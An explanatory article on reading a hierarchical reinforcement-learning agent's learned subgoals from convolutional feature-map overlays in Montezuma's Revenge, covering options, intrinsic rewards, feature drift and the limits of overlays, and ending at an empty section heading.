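# Reading a hierarchical agent's learned subgoals from convolutional feature activations at task milestones

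## What is a subgoal in a hierarchical agent?

A hierarchical agent is a program that learns to act by trial and error and divides the work between two parts. One part chooses a subgoal, and the other chooses the actions meant to reach it. Designers can write the subgoals by hand, but some agents learn them during training, so nobody knows in advance what they stand for. Researchers have tried to interpret these learned subgoals from pictures of the activity inside the agent's vision network.

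One of these pictures comes from *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, in which Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues (2017) trained a hierarchical agent on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In a short run of screenshots, the character takes a sword. A white cloud over the screenshots marks where one part of the vision network, called a feature map, is active, and it appears only as the character takes the sword. Whether this shows that taking the sword was the agent's subgoal depends partly on how the network works and partly on which of several things "the agent's subgoal" refers to.

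### Reward and policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent deals with its environment in a series of steps. At each step it receives the current state (in an Atari game, the screen image), takes an action (a joystick move) and gets back a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. The quantity to maximise is the return, which Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical methods, write as a discounted sum of future rewards:

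$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The sword agent uses $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward 70 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

Extrinsic reward comes from the task itself, such as points in a game. It is sparse when almost every step brings none. Learning by trial and error is then difficult, because an agent that has never scored has no evidence that any action is better than another. One remedy is intrinsic reward, which the agent's own design generates. For example, a designer might have the program give reward whenever the character reaches a marked spot or part of the screen changes.

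### The first room of Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* became a standard test because its rewards are so sparse. The player guides an explorer through a series of chambers. In the first, the explorer has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder to reach a key. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that touching the skull or walking off a platform kills the explorer. The player earns no points before reaching the key, which is worth 100. Opening one of the two doors in the room's top corners earns another 300. The explorer opens a door by touching it while holding a key, and this uses up the key, so the next door needs a new one.

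*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) uses a product of probabilities to explain why the key is hard to reach. The chance of getting the key is the chance of getting down the first ladder, times the chance of getting down the rope, and so on through all five stages. If each stage succeeded by luck one time in ten (a figure chosen only for illustration), all five would succeed one time in 100,000. In the real game, random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Discounting is a minor part of the difficulty. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) puts the key about 70 basic decisions from the start, and at that distance the discounted reward would still be large enough to learn from if the agent ever reached it.

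Early deep-learning agents mostly never got past the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. The deep Q-network (DQN), a well-known Atari-playing agent of the time, scored 0. A3C, the learning algorithm on which Dilokthanakul and colleagues built their agent, also scored 0 after more than 200 million frames of play in the 2017 language-guidance experiments. A method that got past the first room had evidently found a better way to explore, and counting the rooms it visited was a convenient way to measure how much better. The game has three levels, each with 24 rooms arranged in a pyramid. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) used this measure and reported that, after 50 million frames, an agent with a bonus for unfamiliar situations had visited 15 rooms, while one without the bonus had visited two.

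Agents have since gone far beyond the opening room. The best run in *Go-Explore* (2019) scored 18,003,200 points, against a human world record of 1,219,200. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), Mhammedi and Cohan's agents averaged 196,312 points without using knowledge specific to the game. Researchers still use the first room alone as a test. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the whole task is to fetch the key and open a door, for at most 400 points.

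The room is also useful for reading subgoals because it has obvious milestones, meaning events that an observer recognises as progress. One is getting the key, which Klissarov and colleagues call a bottleneck, a point the agent must pass through to reach a larger part of the game. If a hierarchical agent learned sensible subgoals, we would expect getting the key to be among them. That expectation makes the room a good place to look for subgoals, but it also makes it easy to conclude wrongly that the agent has learned this one.

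### Options and the two controllers

Seventy correct decisions in a row are hard to hit upon by chance. A handful of larger ones, such as "go down the ladder", would be much easier. Researchers formalise such a larger decision as an option, a course of action that lasts many steps. An option has three components:

- an initiation function, which fixes the states in which the option may start;
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs;
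- a termination function, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state.

An option for going down a ladder might start anywhere near the top, press "down" while the explorer is on the ladder, and end on the floor below. Many agents simplify this scheme by letting every option start anywhere or by ending each one after a fixed number of steps.

A hierarchical agent also needs a way to select among options, so it is split into two parts. The sword agent's version of this split comes from *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016). A meta-controller receives the screen and picks a goal. A second part, here called the sub-controller, receives both the screen and the goal and picks an action at every step. The meta-controller learns from game points, while the sub-controller learns from an intrinsic reward for reaching the goal. A separate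 component, the internal critic, checks whether the explorer has reached the goal. If so, the option ends and the meta-controller picks again.

The agent of Kulkarni and colleagues learned to collect the key and open a door, scoring about 400 points per episode. The researchers helped it considerably by using objects on the screen, such as the ladders, the key and the doors, as its goals and building a custom detector to find them. This agent's subgoals are easy to read because each one is an item on a list of recognisable objects, but someone has to supply suitable objects for each new game.

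Dilokthanakul and colleagues wanted subgoals that needed no such list, so they used the feature maps of the agent's own vision network. They also simplified the timing by having the meta-controller pick a new subgoal every 100 steps, regardless of what has happened, and left a proper termination condition to future work. No component of their agent detects that a subgoal has been completed, so an observer has to work out what counts as completion from the feature map.

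### Convolutional layers and feature maps

A convolutional layer is a stage of a vision network that slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across an image. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products to get an activation. One filter's activations, arranged by position, form its feature map, also called a channel.

In an image of 4 × 4 pixels, every row is 0, 0, 1, 1, so the left half is dark and the right half is bright. A 2 × 2 filter, in which both rows are −1, 1, moves across the image one pixel at a time. At each position, the filter's numbers are multiplied by the pixels under them, and the sum of the products is the activation. The activation is 0 over the dark area, where every product is 0, and also over the bright area, where the products cancel. Where the filter straddles the border, each of its rows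 contributes 1, so the activation is 2. This gives a 3 × 3 feature map in which every row is 0, 2, 0. The map is active only along the border, so one can fairly call it a detector of dark-to-bright edges.

In that example a person chose the filter, but in a trained network the learning process sets the filter's numbers without labelling what the filter detects. A second layer applies its own filters to the first layer's feature maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges and colours that are much harder to describe.

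Each activation depends on a limited patch of the image, its receptive field. In the example this is 2 × 2 pixels. The network of Dilokthanakul and colleagues takes in a colour image of 84 × 84 pixels. Its first layer has 16 filters of 8 × 8 that move four pixels at a time, and its second has 32 filters of 4 × 4 that move two positions at a time over the first layer's maps. A unit in the second layer therefore draws on four neighbouring first-layer positions in each direction, which lie four pixels apart. Its receptive field measures

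$$8 + (4 - 1) \times 4 = 20$$

pixels on each side, or about 6 per cent of the image's area. The receptive fields of neighbouring units start eight pixels apart and so overlap by twelve. If the filters stay within the edges of the image, each second-layer map comes out as a grid of 9 × 9 activations.

The white cloud in the sword pictures is one of these second-layer maps, enlarged to the size of the screenshot and drawn over it to make an activation overlay. The map's grid is so coarse that the overlay can show only roughly where the activity is. Because the convolutional layers take in a single frame, a unit can respond only to how a patch of the screen looks at that moment, for instance with the character standing where the sword is or with the sword gone, and not to the event of taking the sword.

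### Three meanings of "the agent's subgoal"

One meaning of "subgoal" is the **subgoal signal** that the meta-controller passes to the sub-controller. In the agent of Kulkarni and colleagues, this is an image mask that marks the chosen object's location. In the sword agent, it is a list of 32 numbers, with a 1 in the position of the selected feature map and 0 everywhere else. In the terms of Klissarov and colleagues, this list is an option identifier, or name. The seventeenth position, for example, has no connection to swords or ladders until training creates one.

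The intrinsic reward links the subgoal signal to an event, and people also call this **rewarded event** a "subgoal". For Kulkarni and colleagues, the event is the explorer reaching the chosen object, so the signal and the event match by construction. The sword agent's intrinsic reward instead rewards change in the activation of the chosen feature map, whatever on the screen causes it. Taking a sword might cause that change, but so might jumping near the sword if the map responds to the character's outline.

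A rewarded event can also be oddly specific. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) built an agent that defines each subgoal by a classifier, a test that a game state either passes or fails. Passing the test ends the option and triggers its reward. Each test compares only a few parts of the screen with a stored example. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent discovered one subgoal that is met whenever the explorer appears in a certain region of the screen, in any room. Another requires picking up a key while having exactly one life. Somebody watching that second option would probably report that the subgoal was to get the key, and miss the condition on lives.

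The third meaning is the **behavioural tendency**: the outcome that the sub-controller's behaviour tends towards when it receives a given signal. This is the meaning closest to everyday talk about goals, and a person can study it without looking inside the network. Establishing a tendency takes more than one episode. In a test run that Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate, the meta-controller chooses the key, but the explorer runs into the skull and dies. This doesn't show that the subgoal was to hit the skull, because over many episodes the same agent became good at reaching the key. Establishing a tendency also requires comparing signals. If the explorer goes for the key whichever signal the sub-controller receives, the signal has little to do with that behaviour.

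The three can differ even in an agent that works well. Lintunen and Machado's agent learns its options in pairs, one rewarded for raising the value of a learned feature and the other for lowering it. One option it learned in the first room moves the explorer right and down the ladder, and does the same in a room the agent had not yet visited. "Go right and down the ladder" is the researchers' description of this tendency, and it is a good one, but the reward is defined by a rise or fall in the feature's value, not in terms of ladders.

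Two of the three meanings are known for the sword sequence. Dilokthanakul and colleagues showed the signal by overlaying the map that the meta-controller had selected, and the agent's design defines the rewarded event as a change in that map. The tendency is unknown, because this sub-controller can earn extrinsic reward as well as intrinsic reward. Collecting objects raises the score in *Montezuma's Revenge*, as *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) describes, so the character might have gone for the sword under any of the 32 signals.

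## How can a convolutional feature become a subgoal?

The sword agent's subgoal is an instruction to change the activation of one feature map. This approach builds on two earlier projects, neither of which used features as subgoals. In one, an agent practised controlling its own features to train a better vision network. The other introduced a measure of how well an agent can change one feature without changing the others.

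### Auxiliary control tasks

An agent that almost never scores has few rewards to learn from, but its screen changes all the time. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, used those changes to train an A3C agent through auxiliary control tasks, which are extra reward functions unrelated to the score. Their analogy is a baby that tries to see as much red as possible. The baby has to learn to pull red objects closer, move towards them and cry until a parent brings them, and these skills are useful for many other purposes.

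They proposed two kinds of task. For pixel control, they divided the middle of the screen into 400 cells of 4 × 4 pixels and rewarded changes in a cell from one frame to the next. For feature control, the reward was the activation of a single unit inside the network, and they chose the units of the second convolutional layer. Each cell or unit had its own policy. Training then maximised

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] + \lambda_c \sum_{c} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}[R^{(c)}]$$

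Here $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]$ is the main policy's expected return from the game. Each auxiliary task $c$ has its own policy $\pi_c$ and expected return, and $\lambda_c$ sets the weight of these returns. All the policies share the same convolutional layers, so the main policy can also use a filter that helps with an auxiliary task. The auxiliary policies learn from recordings of the main policy's play and never choose moves in the game. Jaderberg and colleagues left any direct use of these policies to future research.

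The full agent, which combined pixel control with two other aids to learning, averaged 87 per cent of an expert human's score on 13 levels of a three-dimensional maze game, compared with 54 per cent for plain A3C. On three of the levels, Jaderberg and colleagues also compared pixel control with simpler ways of learning from the screen. Learning to control changes in the pixels worked best, followed by learning to predict them and then learning to reproduce the current image. They tested feature control on only one level, where adding it to A3C improved performance. They called this result preliminary, and it left open whether controlling features or pixels was better.

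### Selectivity

Rewarding a unit for being active has a weakness if the aim is to give each feature a distinct meaning. Many units may respond to the same thing, and one action may set them all off. Bengio, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Independently Controllable Features*, wanted features that an agent could change one at a time, in the way a person can push one object around a table without moving the others. They defined the selectivity of feature $k$ as

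$$\mathrm{sel}(s,a,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|\Delta_k|}{\sum_{j} |\Delta_j|}\right], \qquad \Delta_j = f_j(s') - f_j(s)$$

In this formula, $s$ is the current state, $a$ is an action and $s'$ is the next state. $f_j(s)$ is the value of feature $j$ in state $s$, and $\Delta_j$ is the change in that value from $s$ to $s'$. The numerator is the size of the change in feature $k$, the denominator is the sum of the sizes of the changes in all the features, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible next states. If an action changes one feature by 0.3, another by 0.1 and no others, the first has a selectivity of 0.75. Its selectivity would be 1, the maximum, only if no other feature changed.

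Bengio and colleagues tested this on a small square that four actions could push left, right, up or down. Their network was an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It had four features, each with its own policy, and training rewarded both accurate rebuilding and selectivity. Two features learned to track the square's horizontal position and two its vertical position, although the network never received either coordinate. An autoencoder trained without the selectivity term also rebuilt the images accurately, but its features did not separate the coordinates. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017), a follow-up, dropped the rebuilding task and trained on selectivity alone. With two handwritten digits that moved separately, the features still recovered all four coordinates, though learning was slower.

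Both experiments used scenes with a fixed set of objects. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a numbered feature can refer unambiguously to one property of one object only when the set is fixed. If the objects vary from scene to scene, it isn't obvious what "feature 3" refers to, so *Independently Controllable Factors* proposes replacing the numbers with learned descriptions. The objects do vary in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a room may contain a skull, a key, a sword or none of them, and the sword agent has only its 32 numbered maps to represent them all.

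### The feature-control agent, step by step

Dilokthanakul and colleagues adopted the use that Jaderberg and colleagues had set aside, making control of a patch or feature a goal the agent pursues while it plays. They built a pixel-control agent and a feature-control agent, which differ only in their list of subgoals and their intrinsic reward. Each step of play goes as follows.

1. The program shrinks the game screen to the size that the network takes in.
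2. The two convolutional layers described in the previous section turn the image into 32 feature maps, and a further layer condenses these maps into 256 numbers.
3. Every 100 steps, the meta-controller picks a subgoal. It is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one decision to the next, and its inputs include its previous subgoal and the game reward collected since then.
4. The sub-controller, a second recurrent network, picks an action. It receives the condensed image, the previous action, the previous reward and the current subgoal.
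5. The game returns a new screen and perhaps some points. The program compares the new screen with the old one to work out the intrinsic reward.

The feature-control agent's subgoal signal is a one-hot list: one of its 32 positions is 1 and the rest are 0. The pixel-control agent uses a one-hot list with 37 positions. Of these, 36 stand for patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which tile the screen in a 6 × 6 grid, and the last is a "no-op" that brings no intrinsic reward.

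Eight copies of the agent play in parallel. After each stretch of play, called a roll-out, the A3C algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. A roll-out lasts either 20 or 100 steps for the sub-controller, and 20 decisions, or 2,000 steps of play, for the meta-controller. The adjustments also change the convolutional filters, so the subgoals are defined by a network that is still being trained.

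Bengio and colleagues trained their features directly to be selective, whereas Dilokthanakul and colleagues used selectivity only as a reward for the sub-controller, and the A3C loss has no term that pushes the filters towards independence. We therefore shouldn't expect their 32 maps to separate the contents of a room as neatly as Bengio's toy features separated two coordinates.

### What the sub-controller earns

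For the pixel-control agent, the intrinsic reward at step $t$ for patch $k$ is

$$r^{int}(k) = \eta\,\frac{\lVert h_k \odot (s_t - s_{t-1})\rVert^2}{\lVert s_t - s_{t-1}\rVert^2}$$

The current and previous screens are $s_t$ and $s_{t-1}$, and their difference is the change at every pixel. The mask $h_k$ is a grid of the same size, with 1 inside patch $k$ and 0 everywhere else. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two grids entry by entry, which removes all changes outside the patch. The double bars with the exponent 2 mean squaring every entry and adding up the results. The fraction is therefore the patch's share of all the change on the screen. The factor $\eta$ (eta) sets the scale. Dilokthanakul and colleagues chose 0.05 because it gave a reasonable total per episode early in training, and did not tune it.

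If the explorer's jump produces 300 units of squared change inside the chosen patch and a moving skull produces 100 elsewhere, the patch accounts for three quarters of the total change and the reward is 0.0375.

For the feature-control agent, the reward is the selectivity measure applied to whole feature maps:

$$r^{int}(k) = \eta\,\frac{\lVert f_k(s_t) - f_k(s_{t-1})\rVert}{\sum_{k'} \lVert f_{k'}(s_t) - f_{k'}(s_{t-1})\rVert}$$

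Here $f_k(s_t)$ is the mean of all the activations in map $k$ when the network processes screen $s_t$. The bars give the size of a change regardless of its direction, and $k'$ runs over all 32 maps. Suppose that the mean of the chosen map changes by 0.02 in one step, while the changes in all the maps together, including this one, add up to 0.08. The reward is

$$0.05 \times \frac{0.02}{0.08} = 0.0125$$

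That is a good step for the sub-controller. The rewards for the 32 maps add up to 0.05 whenever anything changes, so the average is about 0.0016 per map.

The formula rewards a fall in activation as much as a rise, so a sub-controller that makes a feature flicker is rewarded at every flicker. The reward depends only on the feature's share of the total change, so a change of 0.0002 out of a total of 0.0008 would also have earned 0.0125. And because the program averages over the map before comparing, the reward doesn't depend on where the activity is. In a map of 9 × 9 activations, the change of 0.02 could come from every activation rising by 0.02 or from a single one rising by 1.62. If a spot of activity moves across the map without growing or shrinking, the mean stays the same and the sub-controller earns nothing for it.

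The sub-controller also receives game points. Its total reward is a mixture of the two:

$$r_t = \beta\, r_t^{ext} + (1 - \beta)\, r_t^{int}$$

The extrinsic reward $r_t^{ext}$ is the game's own reward, which the program limits to between −1 and 1, so the 100-point key and the 300-point door both count as 1. The weight $\beta$ (beta) lies between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0$ the sub-controller gets reward only for following its subgoal, and at $\beta = 1$ it still receives the subgoal but gets no reward for following it.

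With $\beta = 0.75$, the step in the example gives a reward of 0.25 × 0.0125, or about 0.003, and taking the key gives 0.75. At the example's rate, the sub-controller would collect about 0.31 over the full 100 steps of a subgoal, less than half the reward for the key. If the chosen map were the only one that ever changed, the sub-controller would collect the theoretical maximum of 1.25, more than the reward for the key. Which reward dominates therefore depends on how well the sub-controller can isolate the chosen map.

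The agent's two kinds of subgoal share their names with the auxiliary tasks of 2016 but differ in most of the details.

| | Auxiliary tasks of Jaderberg and colleagues | Subgoals of Dilokthanakul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 400 cells of 4 × 4 | 36 patches of 14 × 14, plus a no-op |
| Pixel reward | average change in the cell | the patch's share of all change on the screen |
| Features | 2,592 single units | 32 whole maps |
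| Feature reward | a high activation | the map's share of all change, up or down |
| Effect on play | indirect, through the shared layers | direct, because the sub-controller acts on the subgoal |

*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later proposed a way to turn a feature into something closer to the everyday idea of a goal. An option for feature $i$ collects ordinary reward along the way and earns a bonus for stopping in a state where the feature is high. The bonus is $(\bar{w}^i - w_i)\,x_i(s)$, where $x_i(s)$ is the feature's value in state $s$, $w_i$ is its usual weight in the estimated value of a state, and $\bar{w}^i$ is its weight when the feature matters more. This option has an end point that an observer could check, whereas the feature-control agent collects its reward gradually over 100 steps, with no moment at which it has achieved the subgoal.

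### Scores in 2017

Dilokthanakul and colleagues first varied the mixture. They ran both agents with $\beta$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Frostbite*, *Q\*bert* and *Private Eye*, four times for each setting, and compared them with a plain A3C agent. All these runs used 20-step roll-outs.

At $\beta = 1$ the hierarchical agent performed much like the plain one, so the additional recurrent network made little difference, and the effects at other settings must come from the intrinsic reward. At $\beta = 0$ the agents performed very poorly. Thirty-odd subgoals are too few to cover the fine movements that a game demands, and a sub-controller trained without the game score gets no other reward for learning them. The best setting in all four games was 0.75, at which the feature-control agent beat the others on *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Frostbite* and kept up with them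 on *Q\*bert* and *Private Eye*. Too much intrinsic reward lowered scores where points were plentiful, as on *Q\*bert*, where agents with $\beta = 0.25$ scored below the plain agent.

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) found something similar in a different hierarchical agent, described in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Its upper part sets subgoals as directions in a learned space, and its lower part earns intrinsic reward for moving the agent's state in those directions. A version whose lower part received only intrinsic reward did worse than one whose lower part also received game points. Mixing the two rewards seems to improve scores, even though it makes subgoals harder to read.

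Pixel subgoals gave faster learning early on, while feature subgoals generally led to better scores after 100 million frames. Dilokthanakul and colleagues thought features were slower at first probably because a feature map is a poor subgoal until the network has learned to detect something useful, whereas a patch of screen is usable from the start. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. One test would be to give a new agent the filters of a trained one, which should remove the slow start.

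They then compared the feature-control agent with Feudal Networks and with Option-Critic, an agent that learns its options directly from the game score without explicit subgoals. On *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Asterix* and *Zaxxon*, the feature-control agent's best scores were higher than Option-Critic's but lower than Feudal Networks'. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it reached about the same maximum as Feudal Networks with less than a fifth as many observations. Vezhnevets and colleagues had reported up to 2,600 points on that game. This was a strong result for a hierarchical agent in 2017, but later agents have scored far higher.

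The comparison is rough. Dilokthanakul and colleagues warned that the scores were not directly comparable, because their Atari games skipped a random number of frames between decisions, while the other two teams used a deterministic version. The teams also summarised their runs differently. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained 100 agents with randomly drawn settings and plotted the average of the best five, which favours a method that does very well with the right settings and poorly otherwise.

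Two years later, in *Learning and Exploiting Multiple Subgoals for Fast Exploration in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Xing (2019) reused both reward formulas in an agent that receives several subgoals at once: a patch to change, a feature map to change and a direction to move in. The sub-controller earns a reward for each one it satisfies. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents with one, two or three simultaneous subgoals all reached the same final score, but those with fewer took much longer to reach it. The extra rewards evidently sped up learning, and they could do so even if the upper part chose its subgoals poorly. In *Towards better data efficiency in deep reinforcement learning*, Dilokthanakul (2019) likewise attributed the 2017 agents' success to the additional training signal, after a flat agent (one without a meta-controller) matched the feature-control agent's score on *Montezuma's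 Revenge*.

### Features that change during training

A feature map may not respond to the same thing throughout training, because every update to the network alters the filters that produce it. A patch in the top left corner of the screen, by contrast, always covers the same pixels.

Suppose map 17 responds mainly to the explorer's outline early in training. The sub-controller learns to jump about whenever it receives subgoal 17, because jumping changes the outline and earns reward. Thousands of updates later, the same map responds mainly to ropes. The signal is still a 1 in position 17, but jumping no longer earns reward, so the sub-controller has to learn a new response. What the meta-controller learned about when to choose 17 is now out of date as well. In the terms of the previous section, the subgoal signal stays fixed while the rewarded event drifts, and the behavioural tendency changes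 only after a delay.

Dilokthanakul and colleagues had a problem that fits this description. Their feature-control agent's score would climb and then collapse, in what they called "catastrophic drops in performance". They first lengthened the sub-controller's roll-outs from 20 steps to 100, so that each copy of the agent went through one update per subgoal instead of about five. They reasoned that less frequent updates would keep the features, and hence the intrinsic reward, more stable. Longer roll-outs would also let the algorithm trace the consequences of an action further.

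The longer roll-outs led to a much higher score on *Montezuma's Revenge* but reduced the agent's score on *Frostbite* to the level of plain A3C. Dilokthanakul and colleagues suggested that training on *Frostbite* might already have been stable, so that fewer updates only slowed it down. Since lengthening the roll-out changes two things at once, the gain on *Montezuma's Revenge* doesn't show that drifting features had caused the collapses.

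In the notes to their released code, Dilokthanakul, Kaplanis and colleagues describe a second, more specific remedy, a separate branch named "target" that computes the intrinsic reward with a target network. A target network, a device from DQN, is an older copy of the network that the program refreshes only from time to time. The sub-controller therefore trains against a reward rule that stays fixed between refreshes, even as the live filters keep changing. They report that this further improves stability but give no figure. A target network slows drift but does not end it, since each refresh can change the meaning of map 17. They did not report how far any individual map had moved under either remedy.

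Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, observed such movement directly in another hierarchical agent, a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Its subgoals are points in a learned space. They compared where the network placed the same batch of states after 150,000 and 200,000 training steps, and found that some had moved. The agent's exploration relied on counts of its visits to each region of the space, and the movement misled it by mixing old and new positions in those counts. They listed the feature-control agent among earlier systems that learned subgoals without considering stability.

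Their solution adds a penalty to the training of the network:

$$L_s = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\lambda(s)\,\lVert \phi(s) - \phi_{old}(s)\rVert\right]$$

The network's current position for state $s$ is $\phi(s)$, and $\phi_{old}(s)$ is its position before the update, so the penalty grows with the distance that the state moves. The weight $\lambda(s)$ is above zero only for states that the network already represents well, so the penalty holds those in place and leaves newly discovered states free to move. *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that, in a similar robot task, its space did not change significantly from five million steps to the end of training, making it even more stable than that of Li and colleagues' agent.

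Klissarov and colleagues call the problem a fundamental challenge for hierarchical agents, whose parts are defined in terms of one another, so learning in one part changes the task of the others. *S3* (2026) is a recent attempt to stabilise the choice of subgoals by rewarding the upper part for picking ones that the lower part can reach predictably. Agents without a hierarchy have a milder form of the problem. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) explains that any agent that improves also changes the data it learns from, so its features never train against a fixed target.

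Li and colleagues note that fixing the space of subgoals in advance can avoid drift, but requires task-specific knowledge or additional training data. The feature-control agent used neither, so its map numbers have no lasting meaning. An activation overlay of map 17 describes only the saved copy of the network that produced it. An earlier or later copy of the same agent, or a second agent trained from a different random start, may use map 17 for something else.

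## What did the activation pictures show at the key and the sword?

Dilokthanakul and colleagues published overlays for two short stretches of the feature-control agent's play in *Montezuma's Revenge*, when the explorer takes the key in the first room and when he takes a sword in a different room. They found this agent's subgoals "much more difficult" to interpret than patches of the screen, because someone first has to work out what the selected feature map encodes. The overlays were their attempt to do that.

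### Making an overlay

To make an overlay, a researcher runs the trained agent and stops at a frame, which the convolutional layers turn into 32 feature maps. The researcher takes the map that the meta-controller has selected as the subgoal, enlarges it to the size of the screenshot by interpolating between grid points, and draws it over the screenshot in white, denser where the activation is higher. Overlays of several consecutive frames show white patches appearing, moving or fading as the agent plays.

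How such a strip looks depends on the brightness scale. Suppose a map's highest activation is 0.1 in one frame and 2 in the next. If the program scales each frame separately, the brightest spot is equally white in both, but if it uses one scale for the whole strip, the first frame looks almost empty. Dilokthanakul and colleagues don't report which scale they used, so a map that seems to switch on at the sword may have been weakly active all along.

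The pictures may also miss changes in negative activations. Dilokthanakul and colleagues adapted OpenAI's *universe starter agent* (2016), which applies a function to each convolutional layer's output that keeps positive values unchanged and squeezes negative ones into the range between −1 and 0. If they kept this function, the sub-controller could earn reward for considerable changes in a map's negative values without any white appearing in the picture.

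The overlay technique comes from image captioning, where the white areas showed attention weights rather than activations. A captioning network with an attention mechanism writes its description one word at a time. Before each word, it gives every location in the image a weight, and in the simplest version the weights add up to 1. It then averages the features from all locations using these weights, so a location with a weight of zero contributes nothing, and chooses the word from the result. If the white areas cover a dog as the network writes "dog", the network used information from that part of the image to choose the word.

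A feature map doesn't control what the rest of the network receives in this way, because the next layer takes all 32 maps as input. An area that is dark in map 17 may be bright in map 4, and the sub-controller can use it just as well. The subgoal signal enters the network after the convolutional layers, so for a given screen, map 17 is the same whichever subgoal is selected. The meta-controller's choice determines which map the researchers draw and which map the sub-controller earns reward for changing. A cloud of activation over the path to the key is therefore not evidence that the agent is attending to the path.

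### The two sequences

In the key sequence, the selected map is active in front of the explorer, on the path towards the key. Dilokthanakul and colleagues suggest that this "implicitly encourages" the agent to move towards the key, since the agent earns reward by changing the map's activations as much as possible. When they compare the two sequences, however, they say that "the entire path" to the key is highlighted. A patch that stays just ahead of the explorer would produce different rewards from a trail that reaches all the way to the key.

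In the sword sequence, the map is active only when the agent "completes the apparent sub-task" of collecting the sword. The word "apparent" is a fair hedge, because observers inferred the sub-task from watching the explorer. The paper's conclusion makes a bolder claim about the features in general, citing "evidence from our visualisations" that they "are activated by the completion of intuitive subgoals", with the sword as the example. Only the sword sequence supports this claim. In the key sequence, the map was already active before the explorer had completed anything.

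Dilokthanakul and colleagues don't report how they chose the two scenes or how often the pattern recurs. The instructions released with their code explain how to run three of their experiments, but not how to reproduce the pictures. Frequency matters because a striking coincidence is easy to find in enough recordings. As a hypothetical example, if the selected map lit up at the sword by chance in one case out of twenty, a researcher who looked through 60 recordings of the explorer taking the sword would expect to find three like this one.

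The paper also doesn't report what the other 31 maps did. If a dozen of them activated at the same moment, the selected map would be one of many that respond to a large change on the screen, and calling it the sword feature would be misleading. The case for a special connection would be much stronger if none of the others changed. Drawing the same overlays for all 32 maps would have settled this for the two scenes.

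### How precisely can an overlay locate a feature?

A second-layer unit's receptive field, a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, is larger when measured in the game's own frame. That frame is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, so shrinking it to 84 × 84 reduces the height more than the width. In the original frame, the patch measures

$$20 \times \frac{210}{84} = 50 \text{ pixels high} \quad\text{and}\quad 20 \times \frac{160}{84} \approx 38 \text{ pixels wide}$$

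The eight-pixel spacing between neighbouring patches becomes 20 pixels vertically and about 15 horizontally.

The map's grid is 9 × 9 only if the filters stay inside the image. OpenAI's code pads the image by default, adding a border of zeros so that filters can extend past the edge. With the layer sizes that Dilokthanakul and colleagues describe, padding would give an 11 × 11 grid. They don't mention padding, and they had replaced the original four convolutional layers with two larger ones, so they may have changed this setting too. Padding doesn't change the spacing or size of the patches, but it makes the patches at the edges consist partly of zeros.

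Enlarging the map can also misplace the cloud. If the convolutions use no padding, a simple enlargement gives each of the nine columns an equal share of the 84 pixels, which puts the centre of the leftmost column 4.7 pixels from the edge. The image patches that feed that column are centred 10 pixels from the edge, so a cloud there appears about five pixels too far to the left, or about ten in the original frame. The error shrinks to zero at the middle of the screen.

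At this resolution, an overlay can show which part of a room a map is responding to, such as the left or right side. It can't separate the explorer from a sword he is touching, because a patch of 50 × 38 pixels easily contains both. The size of the cloud also doesn't show the size of its cause, because the patches overlap. Each pixel that isn't near the edges belongs to between four and nine patches, and changing it can alter all of their activations.

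The overlap also suggests a much simpler explanation for activity "in front of" the explorer. An overlay draws each activation near the centre of its patch, but whatever triggered it may lie at the patch's edge, up to 19 pixels to one side in the original frame. Suppose a filter responds to the explorer's outline with empty space to its right. The best-matching patches have the explorer near their left edge, so the bright spot appears to his right. If he is walking right, the map seems to mark the way ahead, although the filter responds only to him and would do the same in a room with no key.

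A trail that reaches all the way to the key would have to come mostly from the ladders, rope and platforms along the way. Each patch covers only a small part of the screen, so most of the long route would be too far from the explorer and the key for activations there to be responses to either. The map would then respond to that scenery whether or not the explorer was heading for the key, and only an observer who knew the game would connect the trail to the key. Overlays of the same room with the explorer walking away from the key could have distinguished a response to the scenery from a response to the explorer.

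### Why a bright map need not earn reward

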